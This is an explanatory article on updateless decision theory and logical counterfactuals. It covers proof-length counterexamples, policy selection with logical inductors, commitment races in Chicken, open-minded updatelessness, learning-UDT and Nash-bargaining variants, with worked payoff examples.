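Garrabrant conjectured more generally that short proofs identify what would really follow from a false assumption. *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* describes a program that can output 1 or 2. Outputting 2 is worth 5, and outputting 1 is worth 10 if Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The program outputs 1 if PA proves that doing so is worth 10, and otherwise outputs 2.

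PA can prove that if the program outputs 1, it gets 0:

1. Suppose the program outputs 1. Then PA proves that outputting 1 is worth 10.
2. PA can also verify that the program outputs 1, by checking the proof that the program found. So PA proves that the program gets 10.
3. The program gets 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent PA could do that. So PA is inconsistent, and the program gets 0.

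The program outputs 2 and gets 5. But if PA is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, it would have gotten 10 by outputting 1. The proof length rule gives 0 as the payoff for outputting 1, and PA has no proof of any length that the payoff would be anything else.

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to fix the conjecture by measuring how far a statement is from a set of axioms, but an update to the post reports a counterexample to that version too. *Counterfactual Induction* builds a variant of logical induction on proof lengths. It gives well-defined answers about impossible worlds, but it has to replace ordinary probabilities with a more general kind of "valuation".

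The counterexample depends on a program that reasons about PA's consistency, so it doesn't show that the rule fails for a simple agent and a digit of pi. If Omega announces the rule in advance, it asks such an agent a definite question. But Dai's objection still applies if the agent doesn't know which rule Omega uses, since the agent's code gives no reason to prefer proof length to some other test.

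### Asking before anyone knows the digit

Omega can avoid counterlogicals by telling the agent a digit and seeing how it responds. But this works only if the agent can't check the digit.

Another commenter on Appel's post showed how to pose the question to an agent that will later calculate the digit. Suppose everyone has 10^5 steps of computation today, too few to learn anything about the parity of the 10^10th digit of pi, and will later have 10^100 steps, enough to calculate it. Today, Omega estimates the probability p that the agent will pay $1 if the digit turns out to be even. Later, they both calculate the digit. If it is odd, Omega gives the agent $10 with probability p. If it is even, the agent chooses whether to pay the $1.

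Omega makes an ordinary estimate of what the agent will do in a case that neither of them can yet rule out, and it never has to alter the agent or lie to it. If Omega predicts well, an agent that will pay can expect 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50, while one that will refuse can expect nothing. Calculating the digit by several methods doesn't help, because in the case Omega is considering they would all give an even digit.

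So Slepnev's argument about writing a successor does not need an Omega that alters code. His AI can write P while the digit is still unknown, and Omega can estimate at the same time whether P will pay. Neither Dai's objection nor Appel's complaint about unequal treatment applies to this game. Dai's objection still applies to games where Omega already knows the digit and asks what an agent would do after calculating a different one.

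People play games of the first kind without worrying about impossible worlds. Suppose Alice receives a high or low card and can show it to Bob. If she shows only her low cards, Bob can infer that any card she hides is high, so to bluff she must sometimes hide a low card, even though she would do better in that round by showing it. If the dealer uses a pseudorandom number generator, which card she gets is a mathematical fact that neither player can calculate in time. Bob still only has to estimate how Alice plays each card, not what she would do if arithmetic were different.

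## Fixing the prior after some mathematics is known

An updateless agent that fixes its prior before doing any mathematics may follow a foolish policy forever, while an agent that first learns all the mathematics it can will refuse to pay Omega. A compromise is to learn some mathematics, then fix the prior and use it to choose policies from then on. The agent can then keep treating the 10,000th digit of pi as uncertain without preparing for the possibility that 0 is odd.

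### An early stage that chooses for a later one

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) turns this compromise into an algorithm. It uses a logical inductor, whose prices for mathematical statements improve from day to day. An agent facing problem number n has time to run the inductor up to day n. It first stops at a much earlier day, f(n), and uses that day's prices to choose a policy. Then it runs the inductor to day n and does what the policy prescribes. For example, if f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, an agent facing problem 1,048,576 chooses its policy on day 20.

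A policy here is a program that takes the prices on day n as its input and returns an act. If m = f(n), the agent picks the policy p with the highest value of

E_m( U(x) | f(x) = m and the policy for x is p )

where E_m is the expected value according to the prices on day m. The formula has x in it instead of n because on such an early day the inductor may not yet be trading any sentences about problem n. The agent instead asks how well p would do on an unspecified problem whose policy it would choose on the same day. If we round the logarithm down, day 20 serves for every problem from 1,048,576 to 2,097,151. This vagueness should do little harm, since the policy can look up the later prices for the actual n.

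The algorithm also picks a policy at random now and then. Otherwise, an agent might start out convinced that taking a $10 note would cost it money, never take one, and never find out that it was wrong. The list of policies also has to grow slowly. If it grew too fast, most of the inductor's estimates would be poor, and the policy with the highest estimate would usually be overrated. Slow growth gives traders time to find the leading policies and bet against them.

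Demski calls all this "just a dirty trick", though he knows of no other trick that solves so many problems at once.

### A hard digit and an easy one

Suppose Omega asks about a digit that the inductor can't work out by day f(n) but can by day n. On day f(n), the inductor assigns a probability of about 1/2 to each of "odd" and "even". At Nesov's stakes, a policy of paying then has an expected value of about $4,950, so the agent adopts it. By day n the inductor has found that the digit is even, but under the policy the payment doesn't depend on this, so the agent pays the $100.

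The same agent can also adopt the policy of accepting the straight bet only if the later prices favour "odd". If the early prices reflect the greater accuracy of later prices, this policy is worth nearly $5,000, compared with $4,950 for accepting without looking. The agent therefore calculates before it bets and still pays in the mugging, which is what Slepnev wanted from a logical prior.

If the inductor can work out the digit by day f(n), the price of "odd" is close to zero when the agent chooses its policy. Paying is then worth about −$100, so the agent refuses.

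If f grows more slowly, the agent pays in more of these cases. If we take the logarithm twice, the agent facing problem 1,048,576 chooses its policy on day 4. But the prices on day 4 reflect hardly any mathematics, so the agent will choose badly in many other kinds of problems. Demski regards this as a real trade-off. An agent that pays over easier digits has to give weight to crazier possibilities, and the algorithm does not determine how slowly f should grow.

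In the comments, Stuart Armstrong suggested a shortcut in which the agent looks for muggings at the very start and commits to ignoring the coin in any it finds. Demski replied that the inductor's first prices are too poor for it to recognize a mugging. He also doubted that information divides neatly into things to ignore and things to use. An agent may want the same fact to affect one decision but not another, and a policy can specify this.

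Paul Christiano asked how the algorithm differs from UDT2, an earlier proposal in which the agent chooses a program as its policy and decides how long to think before choosing. Demski answered that UDT2 had never been precisely defined. His algorithm is, and f determines how updateless the agent is.

### Predictors that know less than the agent

The early stage also helps when the agent can outthink its predictor. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or take it along with $1,000 in plain view. A predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expected the agent to leave the $1,000. Suppose the agent can run its inductor to day 1,048,576 and the predictor can only run one to day 1,000. The agent can then work out exactly what the predictor did. An agent that acts on this knowledge also takes the $1,000, since its choice can't change what is in the closed box.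 The predictor can foresee this, so it leaves the closed box empty.

An agent that chooses its policy on day 20 doesn't yet know what the predictor will do, but the predictor has plenty of time to reproduce the choice. At that point, taking only the closed box looks much better, so the agent adopts that policy and finds the million inside.

In another example, someone examines an agent's code and runs it only if the agent will plant flowers. The agent dislikes planting flowers but would rather plant them than never have existed. Policy selection gives the right answer if the early stage hasn't settled whether the agent exists. But it seems natural to give an agent axioms about itself or sensory data, and it could infer from either that it exists. If it does this before choosing a policy, it has no reason to plant the flowers. A designer therefore has to keep some ordinary knowledge out of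 the early stage.

### Crossing a bridge

No choice of f seems to solve a problem called Troll Bridge. An agent gets 5 for staying where it is and 10 for crossing a bridge safely. A troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses on one of the occasions when it is picking its policy at random, and the agent then gets 0. It should plainly cross on all the others. But the agent can reason as follows:

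1. Suppose that by day f(n) the inductor has a proof that crossing leads to 0.
2. The agent won't then choose a policy of crossing, so it will cross only if it picks that policy at random.
3. In that case the troll blows up the bridge, so crossing does lead to 0.

So if "crossing leads to 0" has a proof, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove that a statement is true if it has a proof can also prove the statement. The agent therefore proves that crossing leads to 0 and doesn't cross. Making f grow more slowly only delays this, because f has to keep growing and the early stage will eventually find the proof.

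Demski had not checked the argument in detail. Christiano didn't believe it and suggested looking at what would happen if a trader with 90% of the market's money wanted to cross. Demski expected that trader to lose its money as soon as the proof appeared, at least in the version of logical induction where a sentence's price jumps to $1 once it is proved.

Another weakness of any agent of this kind is that its chosen policy is locked in, as *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* concedes. A clever policy might look for better policies and imitate them, but nothing guarantees that the early stage will pick a clever one. Demski wanted an agent that could keep reconsidering its policy without conflicting with its earlier self, and he thought this approach was unlikely to produce one.

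### Directing a more capable successor

Scott Garrabrant explained in 2017 why this is so much harder for mathematics than for coin flips. In the usual examples, the agent has all the computing power it will ever have from the start, and later it only makes observations. It can therefore write down an action for every possible observation, which its later selves just look up, and the first agent understands everything they will do.

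An agent that is still learning mathematics can't write such a list, because it doesn't have room for every theorem it might one day prove. It must instead choose a program that will think for itself and come to know far more than the agent does. Garrabrant therefore treats updatelessness about mathematics as a problem of delegation, in which a limited agent tries to get a more powerful one to act on its behalf. He says that in most practical cases the limited agent is a human and the powerful one is an AI.

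If an agent's earlier and later selves are never to disagree, the same aims and judgements must govern its decisions throughout. They must be simple enough for the agent to follow at the beginning, and it must still follow them at the end, when it is much more powerful. In policy selection, the prices on day f(n) fill this role. An agent that pays Omega after working out the digit is like an expert following a less knowledgeable employer's instructions, and whether that is a good arrangement depends on how much the employer knew when giving them.

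### Learning what the predictor holds fixed

An agent could use the structure of the game to decide what to learn before it chooses a policy. In the two-bit mugging from *Doubts about Updatelessness*, the stakes are $2 and $1, and the second bit matches the first 75% of the time. An agent that looks at the first bit before choosing a policy can expect $0.625 instead of $0.50.

Looking helps because it lets the agent skip the losing half of the game. When the first bit is 0, a policy of paying is worth 0.25 × $2 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.25.

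However, looking first can do harm if Omega may change the first bit in the case it imagines. Suppose that Omega always imagines a case where both bits are 0, since a 0 in the second bit usually goes with a 0 in the first. An agent that sees a 0 in the first bit before deciding whether to pay will refuse, because paying has an expected value of −$0.25 under its updated probabilities. Omega foresees this and never gives the agent anything.

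An agent that chooses its policy before looking can do better. It can decide to pay only when the first bit is 0, because that is the only case Omega will ask about. It then collects $2 whenever the second bit is 1 and pays $1 when both bits are 0, for an expected value of 0.5 × $2 − 0.375 × $1 = $0.625.

| Agent | Omega keeps the first bit | Omega sets the first bit to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Always pays | $0.50 | $0.50 |
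| Looks at the first bit, then chooses | $0.625 | $0 |
| Chooses a policy for both values before looking | $0.625 | $0.625 |

In the first game, the agent does well by first learning whatever the predictor holds fixed and then choosing a policy for the rest. This information can't hurt on average, because the agent can still choose the policy it would have chosen without it.

In the last row of the table, choosing before looking does at least as well as the rule in both games, but only because the agent already knows about the 75% link when it chooses. Learning first protects an agent from poor early beliefs. An early stage that hasn't yet discovered the link would see no point in a policy that depends on the first bit, so it would always pay and get $0.50.

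The rule also requires the agent to know what Omega holds fixed. This example specifies it, but in general the agent would have to work it out, perhaps for many predictors that hold different things fixed. In doing so, it might learn one of the facts it should have avoided learning.

### Why no rule escapes the trade-off

Soto, who worked on this problem with Demski, argued in 2024 that no rule for choosing what to learn can work in every case. Information lets an agent respond to its situation, but if the agent lets a fact affect its actions, it loses some of its ability to coordinate with the selves it would have been had the fact been different. This tradeoff applies to every piece of mathematics, including the third digit of pi and Fermat's last theorem.

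Soto argues that letting an agent learn everything and then choose which parts to use doesn't solve the problem, because that choice is itself a decision. If it depends on what the agent has learned, selves that have learned different things may choose differently and fail to coordinate. If it doesn't, the agent has in effect chosen in ignorance, with whatever mistaken beliefs it had at the time.

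Soto calls an agent partially updateless if it updates on some things but not others. These agents can't all be ranked from less to more updateless, since one might update on geometry but not on the digits of pi, and another might do the reverse. Policy selection covers only a simple family of them, in which the early stage has access to whatever the inductor has found by a certain day.

#### Racing to commit

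Soto's main example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each would like the other to swerve. Suppose each gets 2 if both swerve and −10 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. A driver who waits to see what the other does and then responds sensibly will never crash. But an opponent who knows this will drive straight, so the sensible driver will swerve and get 1.

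*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the resulting race to commit first. In a game of chicken, if one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve, so each wants to do it first. An agent that works out what its opponent will do and adapts to it has in effect moved second, even if the opponent hasn't acted yet. Each side therefore has a reason to commit before thinking much about the other. Kokotajlo adds that becoming updateless is like making a great many commitments at once, so agents have an incentive to do that early too.

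Suppose a driver who has hardly thought about the other driver's choice is 90% confident that the other will give way. Committing to drive straight on then has an expected value of 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 10 = 1.7, compared with 1 for waiting. If both drivers reason like this, both commit and they crash, even though each chose the best policy according to their prior. More thought would have shown them that the other was probably making the same calculation, but each wanted to commit before thinking that far.

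Even commitments that aren't aggressive can end badly. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies. Both count it as bullying to demand more than a fair share, but they use different formulas for fair division. Years later they meet and go to war. He argues that such capable systems could still fall into this because the pressure to commit early acts on them before they become so capable. He recalls deciding to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, and is now glad that he had no way to bind himself to it.

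*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (Demski, 2019) connects the race to the choice of an early stage. An updateless agent wants to set its policy before everyone else, so that they have to respond to it, but it also wants to know how they will respond. When two such agents meet, they get into what Demski calls "a race to make the most uninformed decision." They have to choose a whole policy, which is harder than choosing a single act, with less time and less knowledge. They also have no reason to trust that their early beliefs match. An agent can coordinate with its other selves because they share a prior, but two strangers who have each set aside what they know may be left with quite different assumptions.

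#### Replies

One reader of Demski's 2019 post denied that anyone can exploit an agent for thinking more. In the game of Chicken, the reader argued, a good agent swerves when it faces a madman, but it can deliberately crash into a clever opponent that became a madman to exploit this. An opponent that foresees the crash won't become a madman.

Another reader asked how a human should play Chicken against the kind of agent the first reader had in mind, a program with enough computing power to work out every choice the human makes. The human should drive straight, because the program will discover this and swerve. The first reader accepted that the program would lose. To crash on purpose, it would have to prove that the human won't swerve and then choose without treating this as a settled fact. That would require updatelessness about mathematics, which nobody knows how to define in general.

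Some of Soto's readers thought that agents could avoid the race by punishing those who start it. One suggested that an agent that learns its opponent has committed to driving straight should also drive straight, just often enough to make the opponent regret committing. With the payoffs above, the opponent gets 3 − 13s from such a commitment if the agent goes straight with probability s. Two agents that toss a coin to decide who swerves get 2 each on average, so the commitment stops being worthwhile when s is above 1/13, or about 8%. But punishing at that rate also lowers the agent's own payoff from meeting a committed opponent, from the 1 it would get by swerving to about 0.15.

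Soto shared the reader's preference for fair outcomes but doubted that the proposal settles anything. The opponent might have committed to punishing anyone whose idea of fairness differs from its own. Whether punishing is wise depends on the agent's prior beliefs about its opponents.

The same reader thought that commitment races can happen only to agents that would be better off not knowing what others have committed to, and that a properly updateless agent is never in that position. Soto replied, much as he had to Yudkowsky, that such an agent can still be wrong about which facts its actions should depend on. Two agents crash in Chicken when they both get this wrong.

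Yudkowsky expects very intelligent agents to find a way to cooperate. Soto answers that some tasks get harder as the agent gets better. More computing power makes it easier to beat a human at Go but not to beat a copy of yourself, and he thinks bargaining is more like playing the copy. He doesn't claim that the trade-off will usually do much damage. Agents might notice that whole areas of mathematics are safe to learn, and an agent that knows something about its likely opponents could rely on such patterns.

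A further comment treats the trade-off as a matter of timing. The agent may already know the facts, as long as it chooses its policy without using them, and it can apply the policy to them immediately afterward. Choosing with so little information is useful because others can follow the reasoning and predict the result, as the weaker predictor does in Newcomb's problem. This makes deliberately ignoring facts seem less strange, but the agent still has to decide which facts to ignore.

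### Whether there is a right place to stop

Richard Ngo asked Demski whether the algorithm could set its own stopping point. The inductor's prices on day f(f(n)) could determine how to use the prices on day f(n), which would then determine how to use those on day n. In the example above, the prices on day 4 would determine how to use those on day 20, which would then determine how to use those on day 1,048,576.

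Soto, replying to Ngo, said that he and Demski had tried something like this. Extra layers give more protection against learning too much, but the agent must then make its first decision knowing even less. He thinks a general solution is impossible. To stop at the right point between learning too little and learning too much, an agent would have to know already which information it wants. It could know that only if it had thought about the question at length, in which case it has already updated, or if it had happened to start with the right prior.

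Demski points out that an early stage can also choose to think for longer and pick the real policy later. An agent with a good prior would therefore work out for itself when to stop thinking and choose. But the early prices would have to be good enough to indicate their own unreliability, and logical induction guarantees essentially nothing about them.

Demski suggested that Ngo look for a method that respects human intuitions about what to be updateless about. An agent that fixes its prior too early may hand over control to beings that we don't think exist, while one that fixes it too late may miss the chance to cooperate with others across many possible worlds. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski wrote that he would be surprised if there were a principled way to find the right point, but also surprised if there were nothing precise to say about it.

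There may be no right point at which to fix the prior, only the point a given agent starts from. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, took this view of priors in an exchange with Dai about how different kinds of agents come to cooperate. In her theory, the outcome when several agents meet depends on their priors, and no prior is best in every situation.

Kosoy thinks this is unavoidable, and uses Chicken to explain why. Any sane agent will swerve to avoid a rock. When two copies of the best possible agent meet, they can't both come out ahead, so at best they toss a coin. With the payoffs above, the agent averages 2 against its copy and the rock gets 3 against the agent, so even the best agent does worse than a rock. Dai was not persuaded, because a rock isn't a decision theory and nobody could decide to adopt it.

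Dai also asked how an agent should choose its prior, and said he would find it pretty unsatisfying if the choice were subjective or arbitrary. Kosoy replied that it clearly is subjective, because an agent does well in worlds that are likely under its prior, and no prior does best in all worlds. She compared this to Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that gives more weight to simpler hypotheses. How simple a hypothesis is depends on the programming language used to describe it, and no language is the correct one. But she expects there to be a correct class of priors, where two priors belong to the same class if neither ever exceeds some fixed multiple of the other. The designer of an AI could have it learn the user's prior, starting from some natural measure of simplicity, and Kosoy claims that any reasonable measure would lead to similar results. She asked Dai what he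 thought was still missing.

A fixed factor between two priors hardly matters in the long run to an agent that updates, because evidence eventually outweighs it, but it can matter a great deal to an updateless agent. Suppose one prior gives "the digit is odd" a probability of 1/2 and another gives it 1/200. Their probabilities for each parity differ by a factor of at most 100, so the two priors could belong to the same class. At Nesov's stakes, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 by the first prior and −$49.50 by the second. Two updateful agents with these priors would agree once they had calculated the digit, but an updateless agent with the first prior would still pay Omega, and one with the second would refuse.

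## Revising the prior later

An updateless agent whose prior gives an odd digit a probability of 1/2 will keep paying Omega even if it later decides that 1/200 would have been more sensible. Open-minded updatelessness would let the agent replace its prior with one that it now thinks it should have started with. The agent would still judge policies by a prior, and it wouldn't condition that prior on its observations.

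In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin proposed letting an agent revise its prior later. Their motivation was the kind of commitment race Kokotajlo described. They worried that AI systems might rush to commit themselves before they had thought of the possibilities that mattered.

### Possibilities the agent had not thought of

Being unaware of something is different from being uncertain about it. Someone playing a board game may never have heard of one of its rules, in which case they don't assign it any probability. If they discover the rule halfway through the game, they can't use conditionalization to take it into account. If they were certain that X or Y was true and then think of a third possibility, Z, conditionalization leaves them certain of "X or Y" and gives Z a probability of zero.

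Macé and colleagues call an agent closed-minded if it ignores such discoveries and keeps its original policy. An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have had at the start, given everything it is now aware of. It then follows the policy that is best by that prior, among those consistent with its past actions.

In their example, Alice plays Chicken against a predictor who moves first and knows her policy. She gets 0 if he swerves and she drives straight, −1 if he drives straight and she swerves, and −10 if they crash. She adopts the policy of driving straight whatever he does, because a normal predictor who expects this will swerve. Then she sees him driving straight at her, and it occurs to her for the first time that some predictors might do this no matter what her policy is.

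Let c be the prior probability that Alice now thinks she should have given to a reckless predictor of this kind. Under the revised prior, her original policy is worth −10c, and a policy of swerving if he drives straight is worth −1, so she should swerve if c is above 1/10. For example, she swerves if she settles on 1/2, which makes her original policy worth −5, but keeps going if she settles on 1/20, which makes it worth −0.5.

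At c = 1/20 Alice crashes, because only a reckless predictor would drive straight at someone with her policy. An updateful agent would have swerved. Seeing the car changed which possibilities Alice's prior covers, but she didn't treat it as evidence about which of them is true.

Macé and colleagues don't say how an agent should set the revised prior. Reverse Bayesianism, an idea from the philosophical literature, keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities the same. Critics reply that thinking of a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. The rule also doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get.

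Macé and colleagues say the agent might also have reason to revise its prior if it discovers better principles for setting priors. They think this could matter especially for logical priors, though they aren't sure good principles for those exist.

### Whether a proof is a reason to revise

A proof that the 10,000th digit of pi is even doesn't seem to be a reason of either kind. An agent that has heard Omega's offer has already thought of both parities, so the proof adds no new possibility, and it isn't a principle for setting priors. Macé and colleagues suggest extending their proposal to mathematics using Pettigrew's framework, in which a proof counts as evidence. But they leave open whether and how an agent should update on such evidence.

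An agent might also not think of a statement until it proves it. According to a reply in the discussion of their post, an open-minded agent should then work out what probability it would have given the statement had it been aware of it from the start, and do what it would have committed to do. This would give Dai's paperclip maximizer the earlier estimate it may have lacked. If it decides that it should have given each parity one half, it hands over the universe. According to the reply, nobody knows how to assign such priors, but this is a problem for every theory that relies on logical priors.

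A new principle could lead the agent to reverse that decision. Nesov's view that an agent learns from mathematics which worlds exist suggests one such principle, that worlds the axioms rule out should get no weight. An agent that came to accept this would have a reason to revise its prior, and it could use the proof to identify which worlds to drop. It would then stop paying. But an agent that finds the principle attractive only after learning that the digit is unfavorable has some reason to be suspicious of that attraction.

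Revising the prior can also help without using the proof. The agent kept paying after it had proved a conjecture because it had started out 90% confident that the conjecture was false. It would stop if it realized that it had never had grounds for more than 50% confidence.

### Paying for the same digit every week

Demski wants a theory that allows more than this. LessWrong's topic page *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which he last edited in May 2026, describes the aim as allowing some probability changes without fully updating on evidence. Under that broader definition, a proof might eventually change what the agent does.

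His argument in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* begins with a version of Counterfactual Mugging in which Omega comes back. An agent pays $100 after tails. A week later Omega asks for another $100 because of the same toss, and says it will do this every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 in every week that it predicted a payment.

Judged by the prior, each week's deal is as good as the first, so a UDT agent pays every time. After 100 weeks, it has paid $10,000 for the sake of $1 million in a world where the coin landed the other way, though it has known for nearly two years that it isn't in that world. Demski expects many people who would pay once to feel foolish by then. He asks anyone who doesn't to replace the coin with a binary digit of pi and consider whether the other value still seems just as real.

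Demski's example did not persuade several of his readers. Dai thought UDT's behaviour in it was fine. Another reader said the case was no different from a single mugging with repeated payments. Demski later accepted that the example persuades only people who already agree with him.

A digit differs from a coin toss in that an agent may eventually work it out by itself. Suppose the agent would have done so on the 1,000th day. If Omega had first turned up on day 1,001, an agent that uses the mathematics it knows would have refused to pay. One reader suggested that an agent who heard the offer earlier might therefore pay until day 1,000 and then stop. There is no such date for an ordinary coin toss, because the agent would learn nothing more about the toss by waiting.

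### Lizard World

Demski finds his next example more persuasive. People who say that UDT pays in Counterfactual Mugging assume that its prior matches the description of the game. A real agent has to learn what situation it is in, so it needs a broad prior that gives some weight to many strange worlds.

One of the strange worlds is home to lizards who value updateful behaviour for its own sake. They will richly reward the agent if its policy is to act as an updateful agent would, including on Earth. Demski gives Lizard World a prior probability of 50%, but a much smaller one is enough to favour refusing to pay if the reward is large. At 1%, paying in a single mugging on Earth adds 0.99 × $4,950, or about $4,900, to the value of a policy. Refusing is the better policy if the lizards would give more than about $490,000 to an agent that refuses.

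The agent will still refuse even after living on Earth for decades without seeing a lizard. No-mega raised a similar difficulty for the original mugging.

Dai replied that updateful agents have the same problem. Such an agent might give a high prior probability to a god who never intervenes but rewards people after death for not eating apples. It would then avoid apples all its life. A reasonable prior would presumably assign both the god and the lizards very low probabilities, and Dai regards working out what priors should contain as part of philosophy. He wasn't convinced that the problem had much to do with learning.

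Demski answered that an updateful agent has three remedies that don't work for UDT:

- Evidence can lower the probability of the god, because the hypothesis also makes claims about what the agent should expect to see. UDT uses only the lizards' prior probability.
- A prior that favours simple hypotheses penalizes a god with detailed views about apples on Earth. The lizards might reward the same conduct in a great many worlds, so their hypothesis needn't mention Earth at all.
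- A designer can correct an updateful agent's estimates of how good various outcomes will be. This does nothing to the prior weight of Lizard World.

The second point is weaker than the others. If the lizards can offer only limited rewards and spread them over many worlds, what the agent does on Earth may have little effect on the rewards. Demski notes that the lizards could get around this by rewarding only agents that refuse every mugging in every world.

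Another reader thought that worlds with the opposite incentives might cancel out the lizards. Demski conceded that he had overstated the problem, but he still expects UDT with a broad prior to make many choices that depend more on imaginary alternatives than on the world it is in.

Dai is right that a good enough prior would solve both problems, but UDT needs a better prior than an updateful agent does. An updateful agent can start with thousands of foolish hypotheses if evidence will eventually count against them. An updateless agent's prior must give each such hypothesis so little weight that the rewards the hypothesis predicts never affect a decision.

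### Learning-UDT

Demski turns this requirement into a condition he calls learning-UDT. Let P₀ be the agent's first prior, and let Pₙ be P₀ updated on everything the agent has observed by time n. The agent satisfies learning-UDT if, for every n, there is a time after which all its decisions maximize expected utility according to Pₙ.

Since this includes n = 0, the agent must eventually act as ordinary UDT would with its first prior. It must also eventually act as though it had updated on what it knew at time 1, time 2 and so on. It can do all of this only if these priors eventually lead to the same acts.

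The best policy depends on the prior when Omega keeps asking about one digit. Paying every week forever is best under P₀, but refusing is best under the prior that includes a proof that the digit is even. If Omega instead asks about a new digit each week, always one the agent hasn't yet been able to calculate, paying in all the later weeks is best under every Pₙ. A learning-UDT agent can therefore keep paying when asked about new digits.

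The condition thus requires P₀ to give little weight to worlds whose payoffs depend forever on what the agent does in other worlds. Demski compares this to a common assumption in theories of learning, that no single mistake is fatal. An agent can't explore freely unless its world is that safe, though nobody thinks the real world is. Demski doesn't know whether a prior can meet this condition and still be broad enough to learn from.

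He also describes a condition, Eventual Learning, that allows the agent to change priors. At time t, the agent chooses policies using the prior P_f(t), where f(t) lags behind t but grows without limit. This resembles policy selection, in which an early stage of a logical inductor chooses a policy for a later one.

Suppose f(t) is the base-2 logarithm of t, rounded down, and the agent learns in week 10 that the coin landed tails. It stops paying in week 1,024, when f(t) reaches 10. By then it has paid $101,400 in 1,014 payments over about 19 and a half years. The agent also eventually drops Lizard World if its evidence rules that out. Demski uses Eventual Learning to show that UDT can refuse to learn in a way that seems bad, but he doesn't claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning.

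A reviewer of his essay agreed that no agent can be perfectly updateless and also learn, and proposed being updateless about physics while learning about logic. Such an agent could keep paying for the same coin indefinitely, but not for the same digit. The reviewer expects this to lead to something like Eventual Learning but hasn't proved it.

### Nosy neighbours

Slepnev thought that even an updateless agent could find out what it ought to value. In his example, one envelope contains $100, another leads to a loss of $10,000, and a long computation shows which is which. An updateless agent with time to run the computation will do so and open the envelope with the $100, because that is the best policy by its prior.

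*Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) describes a case where this fails. People build a superintelligent machine before they know whether human values favour puppies or rainbows, and give each possibility a probability of one half. The machine can find out which is true within seconds. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies, which are harder to make, is worth 90 if people value puppies. The wrong choice is worth 0.

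| Policy | Each hypothesis values only its own world | Each also values the other world equally |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbows in both worlds | 50 | 100 |
| Puppies in both worlds | 45 | 90 |
| Make what people value in each world | 95 | 95 |
| Make the opposite in each world | 0 | 95 |

In the middle column, the best policy is to find out what people value and make that. In the last column, each hypothesis is what Demski calls a nosy neighbour. If the puppy hypothesis is true, people want puppies even in the world where they would have valued rainbows. Making rainbows in both worlds is then worth 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100, and the machine makes them even if it learns for certain that people value puppies.

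The hypotheses have to be very nosy for this to happen. If each gives the other world a fraction k of the weight it gives its own, rainbows everywhere are worth 50(1 + k) and matching is still worth 95, so rainbows win only if k is above 0.9.

Slepnev wasn't sure that nosy hypotheses made sense. In his envelope example, a nosy hypothesis would be that the left envelope contains $100 even in the world where the right one does. Demski replied that mathematics gives nosy hypotheses a definite meaning. Some mathematical truths describe what a program that simulates rainbow-world would do, and they are equally true in puppy-world. He calls them "windows to other worlds". Someone already has values of this kind if they care about the abstract patterns in Conway's Game of Life, a simple mathematical system that generates moving shapes on a grid, and not just the patterns on some screen.

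The logical mugging relies on something similar, Omega's altered copy of the agent's program. An agent that has proved the digit is even, but still pays for the sake of the odd-digit world, is acting like the machine that makes rainbows even though it knows people want puppies.

A prior over false mathematics can include many more such worlds. For any theorem the agent hasn't yet proved, its prior could include a world where the theorem is false and lizards reward the agent for some peculiar conduct in our world. An updateful agent stops considering that world once it proves the theorem, but an ordinary UDT agent with a logical prior keeps doing what the lizards reward, even though it has proved that they couldn't exist.

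### Letting the hypotheses bargain

*Geometric UDT* proposes treating the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation in which none can lose everything to the others. If they fail to agree, the agent does what an updateful agent would do. Among the policies that give every hypothesis more than this fallback does, the agent picks the one with the highest product of gains. Economists call this the Nash bargaining solution.

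With nosy neighbours, the fallback is to match, meaning the machine makes what people turn out to value. This gives the puppy hypothesis 90 and the rainbow hypothesis 100. Making rainbows everywhere would give the puppy hypothesis nothing, so it can't replace the fallback. No other policy is better for both hypotheses, so the machine matches.

The agent still maximizes expected utility, but under a prior that can differ from its honest estimate. In this example, matching is among the best policies if the puppy hypothesis has weight 10/19, or about 53%. Demski calls such a prior "fair". It is a revised prior in the open-minded sense, and the agent can arrive at it without any proof or observation.

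A reader objected that if both hypotheses really are nosy, rainbows everywhere is the right answer. Demski distinguished between valuing a mixture of puppies and rainbows and not knowing which of them we truly value. He argued that in the second case the bargain serves our true values better, whatever they are. That is true compared with an updateful machine, if there are gains to share. Compared with rainbows everywhere, matching is better by 90 if people truly value puppies and worse by 100 if they value rainbows.

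Demski also admits that a single pair of directly opposed hypotheses can block every agreement. Any gain under one hypothesis is a loss under the other, so the product of the gains can't rise above zero.

Under this bargain, whether the agent pays Omega in the mugging can depend, awkwardly, on how the designer divides up the prior. If "odd" and "even" are separate parties, the fallback is to refuse, and the even hypothesis would veto paying because it would lose $100 and get nothing in return. In Leong's game, where always paying yields $9,900 whatever the digit is, both would agree to pay. If the two parities instead belong to a single hypothesis with even odds, paying in the mugging is worth $4,950 to that hypothesis, so the agent pays.

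In his 2024 essay, Demski used a different fallback and got a compromise. Omega visits five times with the same coin, the agent starts with $500, and a failure to agree leaves each party with nothing. The parties then maximize the product of their final wealth:

| Payments | Wealth if heads | Wealth if tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
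| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

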